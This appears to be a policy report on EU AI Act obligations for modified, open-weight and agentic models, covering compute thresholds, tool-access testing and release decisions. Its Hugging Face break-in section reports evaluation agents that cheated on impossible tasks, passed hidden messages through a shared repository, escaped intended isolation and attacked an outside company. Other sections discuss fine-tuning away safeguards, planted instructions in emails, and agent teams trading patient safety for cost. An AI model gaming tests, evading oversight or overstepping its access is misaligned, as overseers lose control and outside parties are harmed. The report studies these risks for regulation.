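It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. Suppose the Lyon company sends examples to the laboratory, and a copy of the model is fine-tuned on the laboratory's servers, where the resulting weights stay. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which points to the laboratory.

Changes around the model probably do not count as modifying it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) class better prompts and access to tools as techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified. Their study was only outside advice to the Joint Research Centre, but the compute rule has the same effect, because the Lyon company can connect the model to a hospital's servers, and greatly extend what the model can do there, without using any training compute.

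The threshold depends on what the modifier can find out:

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold, in floating-point operations |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Not enough to estimate it, and the model has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Not enough to estimate it, and the model does not have systemic risk | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 |

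The fallback values can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 for a modifier who knows this figure and sixty times lower for one who cannot know or estimate it. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore lets companies that adapt its model use the main rule.

The Commission places the line at such large modifications because, when someone retrains a model with systemic risk on this scale, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" and so cannot allow for it in its own assessment. This implies that the original provider is expected to foresee at least the common kinds of smaller change. The Commission also reasons that a modification this large will normally use a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. It chose a relative threshold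 because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model.

A modifier that becomes a provider only has to cover the modification and the data used for it in its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, and the guidelines do not expressly limit its risk assessment to the modification.

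### A worked example

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training compute of 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a modifier is

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25.

Someone downloads the model and fine-tunes all its parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books. Using the same estimate as for the original training, six operations per parameter per token, this takes about

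6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19.

That is about 1/400,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would need more than 4 trillion tokens, a third of the 12.5 trillion that the same formula implies for the original training. When a modifier trains all the parameters in this way, whether it meets the one-third threshold depends, in effect, on how much data it uses.

The calculation does not depend on what the data contains. Training on a hundred books' worth of IT manuals may make the model slightly better at answering questions about printers, while training on the same amount of text containing examples of the model helping to write malicious software may make it far more dangerous than the original. The compute is 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in both cases, so the indicator suggests that neither modifier is a provider.

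Since compute is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle argue that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk. But its FAQ states, more flatly than the guidelines, that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who relied on that statement would have a good defence, at least against a fine. In practice, nobody will assess the danger from a copy without safeguards unless the original provider's risk assessment covers it.

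### Open-source exemptions and planned safeguards

A provider that publishes its model's weights under an open licence can be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to integrators and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights reveal little about either.

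The Commission interprets the conditions strictly. Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence for research only does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider may not charge for the model, make paid support a condition of access, or offer it only on its own website with advertising. It can sell optional services and prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

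None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, and none covers the Article 55 duties. They exist because an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to achieve, and because open models help research and innovation. Neither reason has much to do with the danger a model poses, since being able to inspect the weights does not stop anyone from using them in an attack. The California laboratory therefore has the same duties for its downloadable model as it would if it only sold access.

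Keeping the weights private does not take a model out of the class either. Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, a provider that contests its model's classification cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards. A laboratory might promise to filter every request and admit only vetted customers, but the Commission would still regard the model as posing risks that need continuous assessment. These measures would count towards the mitigation that Article 55 requires. The provider has a better chance if it can show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

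### Criticism of the compute test and possible alternatives

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but values it because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The main objection is that thresholds of this kind miss modifications that use little compute but still increase risk, such as a small amount of fine-tuning to remove safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* raised this objection in March 2025, before the guidelines were published. A developer could also stop just below the threshold.

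The Commission's guidelines give no rule for adding up successive modifications. Suppose three companies modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, one after another, each using 6 × 10^24 operations. Together they use 60% of the original compute, but each stays below the one-third threshold.

A similar gap affects which models enter the systemic-risk class. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines confirm this. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 itself, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. If another company adds the same 2 × 10^24, it stays below the 3 × 10^24 threshold for becoming a provider. On that indicator alone, nobody has to notify the Commission about a model that would otherwise belong in the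 class.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is another weak point. The Commission does not require a developer to count the compute that went into the larger model. Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the draft guidelines, argued that the distilled model should still be presumed to have the larger one's generality and capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the Act's definitions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act does not clearly define an AI model, which makes it hard to tell when a change creates a new one and whether some modified models are regulated at all. High-risk systems raise a comparable problem. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer could steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if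 the effect was the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour. In the method they favour, testers score the original and the modified model on a set of broad capabilities and add up the differences. With invented scores of 5, 4, 6 and 5 before a modification and 5.5, 4, 6.8 and 4.9 after it, the distance is

0.5 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.4.

If this exceeded a set threshold, the result would count as a new model. The other method compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer in a multiple-choice test and corrects for agreement by chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and chance alone would produce 0.6, the similarity is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. This method is better at detecting narrow changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions.

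The capability method could miss the same case that measuring compute misses. A copy without safeguards may be no more capable than the original, so the two could get the same scores and the distance between them would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities do not. They suggest adding propensities to the comparison but leave this for future work. They also don't set a threshold, which they consider a policy choice.

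They raise a difficulty for the Commission's reasoning about foreseeability. They know of no technique that can establish in advance the limits of how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. An original provider can foresee that people will remove safeguards, but it cannot calculate from the compute used how much the risk will increase, so it has to try the modification and test the result.

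Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. They are concerned about cases such as an organisation using little compute to fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Their test fits the Commission's criterion of significant change better than compute alone does. But many small modifiers would have to examine risks before they knew whether the rules applied to them, and people who remove safeguards on purpose are the least likely to do so.

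The European Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop, but no revision has been confirmed. In May 2026, the page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are more likely to be mistakes than signs of a new version, because its description matches the 2025 text, including the 10^23 criterion.

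## Assessing tool access and the systems built around a model

The Lyon company does not become the model's provider by connecting it to a hospital's servers, so the laboratory has to assess in advance what the model could do with such a connection. This assessment involves four of the Code's deployment factors: access to tools, computing power and physical systems; scalability; the level of human oversight; and interactions with other AI systems.

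### How the surroundings change what a model can do

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program, known as a scaffold or harness, that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the model's output requests a tool, for example to run a command, the program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out. The model's weights don't change, but the loop lets it try something, read the error message and try something else.

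The damage an AI agent can do depends on what it is connected to. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, can harm only what is inside the sandbox. With internet access, an agent can attack other people's computers or send out private data. It also reads web pages and emails in which strangers may have planted instructions. An agent connected to a hospital's ventilation or power supply can also damage physical systems.

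Inference compute, the computation spent on running a finished model, limits how long the loop can continue. Developers usually count it in tokens. Scalability adds copies. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each copy of a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%. This estimate can be too high if the copies all fail for the same reason, because adding more then barely helps. It can be too low if the copies share what they find, because together they may manage something none could do alone.

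A person who approves each command slows the agent down and can stop it. Customers have a reason to relax this condition, because approving commands takes staff time.

### What tests with different budgets and tools have found

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how inference compute affects benchmark scores. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Every model had the same simple scaffold and could submit answers repeatedly. Each attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The table compares scores at evaluators' typical compute budgets with scores at larger ones.

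| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
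| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error of about 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The cybersecurity results matter more for the Code. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. If a laboratory stopped such a test at a few million tokens, the score would reflect the token limit as much as the model's capability. Newer models also scored higher at large token budgets, so McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed budget may understate capability more as models advance.

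More compute does not help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget. On another security benchmark, BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. A provider therefore has to measure the effect of compute separately for each risk scenario.

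Giving a model tools can also change whether it refuses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each harmful request to a model in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording meant to pressure the model. The tools included ones for making wire transfers and placing trades. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, such as those that left out a required approval. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the version with tools but no added pressure led to an unsafe call in 10% of cases for the best of the five models and 52% for the worst. The best model, Command R 7B, used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those uses were unsafe.

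An integrator's instructions to the model had a large effect. Safety reminders, used in place of neutral instructions, cut the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 37% to 11%. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised the rate for Mistral 7B from 25% to 49%. The five models are small or old compared with those in the systemic-risk class, so these rates may not apply to models in that class. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the access. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a refusal in chat as evidence of how an agent will act.

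### What the Code requires a provider to do

The laboratory's first task is to list the systems it has to consider. Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers integrations planned or considered for the model, and those already used with similar models if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, if the laboratory knows that agents built on a rival's model already pay invoices, it has to consider payments even if no customer has asked for them, unless it can rule out that use of its own model.

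It then has to build matching test set-ups. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to match both the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools, and what relevant misusers could get out of the model. One set-up will rarely do both. The Lyon assistant might have filters, spending limits and a person who approves commands, while a criminal would remove as many of these as possible and spend longer on the scaffold. Tests of scenarios that involve physical systems will usually have to use a simulator.

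The Code does not specify how large a budget to assume for misusers. Its glossary describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but this description concerns protection against theft of the weights. If such a group spent a tenth of that money on tokens, at an invented price of €5 per million, it could buy 20 billion tokens, enough for 400 runs of 50 million tokens each. For evaluations, Appendix 3.4 requires enough compute for long runs, parallel execution and repeats. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

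Next, under Measure 7.3, the laboratory records its assumptions about how the model will be used, precisely enough for someone to check them later. For example, it could write that integrators' agents use at most 5 million tokens per task, that no customer runs more than 20 copies at once, and that a person approves every payment. "Integrators will use the model responsibly" is too vague to check.

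The laboratory can turn the same assumptions into triggers for reassessment. Measure 7.6 lists changes that can undermine the reasons for accepting a risk, including additional tools, increased inference compute and material changes in how others integrate the model. An update may therefore be due even if the laboratory has changed nothing. The Code does not define "materially", so the provider has to set the thresholds. Measure 1.2 separately requires lighter tests at trigger points, which the provider can define by inference compute or affordances. The laboratory might repeat a short test whenever typical token budgets double, and carry out a full assessment before first letting its own product move money.

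### How the assessment can fail

The most basic failure is weak elicitation, where testers do not bring out what the model can do. They may have used a small budget or a poor scaffold, or the model may have refused tasks that a criminal could get it to attempt. A low score then looks like evidence of safety. The Code tells evaluators to look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results, and lists weak elicitation among the uncertainties the safety margin must cover.

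Tools connected after testing are harder to assess because their effects combine. An agent that only reads email can at worst be misled by it, and one that makes payments only on a clerk's instruction is fairly easy to control. An agent that does both might pay a stranger who sends it a convincing email. Ten tools make 45 pairs, plus larger combinations, so a laboratory cannot test them all. It can instead group the tools by what they allow, such as reading untrusted text, seeing private data or acting on the outside world, and test combinations of the groups.

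Conditions at the customer's site may also be looser than those in the test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Results in Anthropic's offices were much better with improved models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO". But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The sums were trivial, but the test in the developer's own offices was a poor guide to how the agent would perform elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. If the hospital switches off approval for some commands, the Lyon company may not notice, and the laboratory is even less likely to.

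### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an evaluation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal package repository that was connected to the internet.

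The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many of the tasks were impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in the repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored its tasks. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

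Communication let the agents divide up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. Testing each agent alone would not have shown what they could do as a group.

OpenAI, the developer, chose the tools, the shared repository, the number of agents, their budgets and the reduced safeguards, with no integrator, customer or criminal involved in the set-up. It did not intend the agents to communicate or reach the internet, but they did both by exploiting weaknesses in infrastructure it had given them access to.

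The safeguards also depended on configuration. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the protections it uses for customers. In a later test based on ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a best case that OpenAI measured itself, but it suggests how much the software around a model can matter. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report also states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

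Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. The evidence is therefore stronger for the number of messages than for why the agents acted as they did.

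Since a provider's own use of its model also counts, the provider should include test environments among the configurations it must assess. The incident may also matter to other laboratories, because Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents involving "a similar model" as a reason to update a Model Report.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

The agents at OpenAI broke out of their assigned roles, but agents can cause a different problem while staying within theirs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five Claude models. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

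In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were incompatible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the lowest possible average was

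(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams tended to give up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the other two models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A provider therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from a test of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

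Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they found it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation was weaker for the news task.

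Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote for everyone, with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. The results come only from Claude models and from tasks that force a trade-off. But an integrator that builds a team of agents decides whether to give one of them this role, so the laboratory could test teams with and without it and pass on the results.

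### One model in three configurations

Suppose the California laboratory sells its model as a chatbot and a coding agent, and the Lyon company uses the same model to pay a hospital's suppliers.

| Configuration | Who set the conditions | What the laboratory could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window without tools | Laboratory: instructions, filters and usage limits. User: carries out every step | How much the model helps a person plan and carry out an attack |
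| Coding agent with network access | Laboratory: scaffold, sandbox, default network access and token budget. Customer: which files it can reach and whether it asks before running commands | Hacking tasks at rising budgets, with approval switched off, in a simulated network, with one copy and with many |
| Payment agent | Lyon company: payment tool, instructions and spending limits. Hospital: who approves payments. Laboratory: trained refusals and limits on access | Payments through a simulated bank, with forged invoices, planted instructions and missing approvals |

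In the chat window, the laboratory controls almost everything except what the user does with the answers. The coding agent is still the laboratory's product, so the laboratory knows the default settings and can test the less cautious ones it lets customers choose.

Assessing the payment agent involves more guesswork because the laboratory may never see the finished product. But it could have built a stand-in with a simulated bank and compared the requests the model refuses in chat with the payments it makes in the simulation. It could also have varied the model's instructions, since the Lyon company will write its own.

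The provider could not have known how the hospital would supervise the agent. In an invented example, the hospital pays 2,000 invoices a month, and the agent accepts two fraudulent ones, or 0.1% of the total. A clerk who checks every payment and catches 90% of the fraud lets through 0.2 a month. Later the hospital asks the clerk to check only payments above €1,000, which make up 5% of the total. If fraud is equally common among large and small payments, the clerk now sees 0.1 fraudulent payments a month and catches 0.09, so 1.91 get through. If the fraudulent amounts were similar, losses could rise almost tenfold even though the model's weights, tool and instructions had not changed.

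The laboratory's concern is that thousands of companies might build similar agents on its model, and that one planted instruction might work on all of them. Two bad payments a month at one hospital are not a systemic risk. The laboratory can estimate the wider risk by measuring how often the model makes a fraudulent payment when nobody is checking. The Lyon company would need the same figure to decide which payments a person should approve.

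## Choosing how to release and distribute a model

After testing its model with tools, the California laboratory has to decide who can use the model and how they will access it. This choice is one of the Code's deployment factors, and it also determines how many of the others the laboratory can influence later. If the Lyon company's payment agent turns out to be unsafe, the laboratory can cut off the agent's access to a hosted model but not to a downloaded one.

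### What the provider can still control

| Release option | What the provider can still see | What it can still change | What it can restrict or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything its staff do with the model, if it keeps logs | Weights, tools and safeguards | Any run, or the whole model |
| Access for vetted users | Who the customers are and, if the contract allows, what they do | The same, for every customer at once | One customer's access, or everyone's |
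| General access through an interface | Requests and answers, but often not who is behind an account or what they do next | The same, for every user at once | Accounts, countries, functions or the whole service |
| Third-party cloud | Whatever the contract provides, perhaps only usage totals | New versions, once the cloud company installs them | Whatever the contract allows, with the cloud company's help |
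| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer's training examples and the use of the resulting copy | Which examples it accepts, and the filters around each copy | A customer's copy, or the whole service |
| Open weights | Downloads from its own page, and whatever becomes public | Future versions only | Its own download page, and the licence of a user it can identify |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring, request filters and user bans require control over access. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded copy, but people with the weights can often remove them easily.

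If a provider offers the same model by several routes, its control over the model depends largely on the least restrictive one. The California laboratory can ban a criminal from its paid service, but the criminal can download the model instead. To avoid this, a provider can publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one on its own servers.

### Staged access

Measure 5.1 requires a provider's safeguards to suit its release strategy and lists staged access as one example. Samwald and colleagues mention limiting access to vetted users, expanding it gradually as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights at first.

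*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version, in which a developer must complete a staged release through an interface before publishing the weights. Its survey asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but staged release was not among the eight that stood out across all the risks. Filtering inputs and outputs was among those eight, although a provider can enforce it only while it controls access. The survey is evidence of expert opinion in 2024, before the Code existed, not of how well the measures work.

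Staging is useful only if the provider can still change its plans in response to what it learns. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. That left eleven days for testing. On 23 July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders.

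Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. The results may not have justified a delay, because K3 was well behind the leading closed models. But four days would have left little time to act on more concerning results. Moonshot is not on the European Commission's list of signatories, so it has not committed to staging access as the Code describes.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

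Measure 4.2 applies when a risk is unacceptable or foreseeably will be soon. The provider must then keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. A restriction can be as mild as a change to the licence.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions are a reasonable guide for models. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall aims to get a product back from the people who have it, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching it off, but the Turin hospital's assistant would then stop working the same day. AISI lists protection from such changes as a benefit of open weights.

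A provider that has published weights can delete them from its own page, ask repositories and cloud companies to do the same, and tell integrators to stop using them. It can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. These steps work only on people who cooperate. If the owners of 99% of 10,000 copies delete theirs, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can post the model online again. The Commission can order a recall, but its order would have the same practical limits.

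A licence can give the developer some influence over large companies. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The condition does not cover internal use, and criminals would ignore it.

A provider that publishes weights has to be confident that the risk will stay acceptable for as long as people might keep copies. The weights will be the same in three years, but attackers may have better scaffolds, cheaper computing power and new ways to remove safeguards. The provider has to allow for this in its safety margin before release, because it cannot reverse the decision afterwards.

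### Two release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first.

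*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the model, adds that classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests. This makes sense for people who need to write attacks to test their own software. But because Anthropic relied on vetting instead of blocking, someone who stole a partner's login might have had fewer requests blocked than an ordinary user of a public model.

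Anthropic later split access to a newer model in a similar way. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, Claude Fable 5.1 has been available to everyone since September 2026, and vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos 5.1. Under the Code's glossary, these would be two versions of one model, and the risk assessment would have to cover both.

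OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and hoped the release would enable new kinds of research.

Before the release, OpenAI investigated whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the "High" capability threshold in its internal safety policy for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this fine-tuning itself, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the threshold. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it might add slightly to those capabilities, and judged the "net new harm" to be limited. OpenAI said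 these results "contributed to our decision to release". METR (2025) reviewed the testing method but did not evaluate whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

The release of gpt-oss-120b came three days after the EU duties began to apply to new models, but Article 55 probably did not cover the model automatically. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, are also below that threshold, at 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24.

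### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models is an example of the marginal-risk argument, under which a release matters only for the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause. If criminals using today's downloadable models cause €100 million of damage a year, and a new model would raise this to €110 million, the marginal risk is €10 million a year, even if every criminal switches to the new model.

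Under this argument, developers are not blamed for harm that would have happened anyway. The argument also allows for the benefits of open weights, among which AISI mentions private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and safety research that requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

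One objection to the marginal-risk argument is that small steps add up. Suppose each of twelve successive releases increases the damage by 10% over the one before. The total rises from €100 million to

100 × 1.1^12 ≈ €314 million.

Every developer could honestly report a small marginal risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The Code limits this argument but does not rule it out. Under Measure 3.1, a provider can study what other models on the market can do and use the results in its risk estimates. But the provider's capability tiers for the four specified risks do not become less strict just because a competitor has published a similar model.

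Appendix 2 of the Code has a narrower version of the comparison. A provider can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have gone through the full assessment with a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, and the two models' affordances and safeguards must not differ in ways that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk. The last condition makes it hard to justify publishing weights by comparison with a model available only through an interface. However, small capability increases don't count if they don't materially increase the risk, and the appendix does not expressly prevent a provider from using each newly assessed model as the next reference.

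Nobody knows the baseline precisely, which is the other difficulty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap between the best open and closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its October 2026 figure for cyber capabilities is six to seven months. AISI found a cyber gap of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

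How far open-weight models appear to lag behind closed ones depends on the test. CAISI (2026) judged the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind overall. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it matched a closed model released five months earlier, but in a long simulated attack it did worse than one released seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. This may be because developers can train on public test questions or tune their models to them. A developer that used only public benchmarks could then overestimate what is already available and underestimate what its own release adds.

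Comparing capabilities can also miss the effect of price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same money. A release could therefore add to the risk even if the model has no new capabilities.

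Open models can do harm even if they trail closed models by several months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The fact that closed models could do this earlier does little to protect a hospital that is slow to install updates.

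### When the security duties end

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Samwald and colleagues list measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and regular attack exercises. These duties end for a model once its provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

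Both rules make sense because a provider gains little by guarding weights that are already public, and a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available.

However, the rules give providers an incentive to publish a model's weights, because publishing ends the continuing cost of guarding them. Measure 4.2 limits this incentive by allowing publication only if the risks remain acceptable when the weights are publicly available. But where the risk is close to the limit and the provider sets its own criteria, the savings could influence the decision.

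The exemption also makes one company's security duties depend on what other companies release. If open models remain four to eight months behind, a closed model that leads today could become exempt within about a year. A single developer could end the Commitment 6 duties for many weaker models by publishing a very capable one.

Commitment 6 does not specify which capabilities count in the comparison, so it is unclear whether a model that is worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at biology would be exempt. Since the commitment's purpose is to keep the risks from theft acceptable, the better reading is that the model must be inferior in every capability relevant to those risks. The comparison is between single versions, so an ordinary version could be exempt while a more capable one is not.

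The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. On a literal reading, the downloadable model in the comparison must therefore also have systemic risk. A provider that relied on a Chinese model trained with less than 10^25 operations would then have to show that the Chinese model nevertheless has systemic risk.

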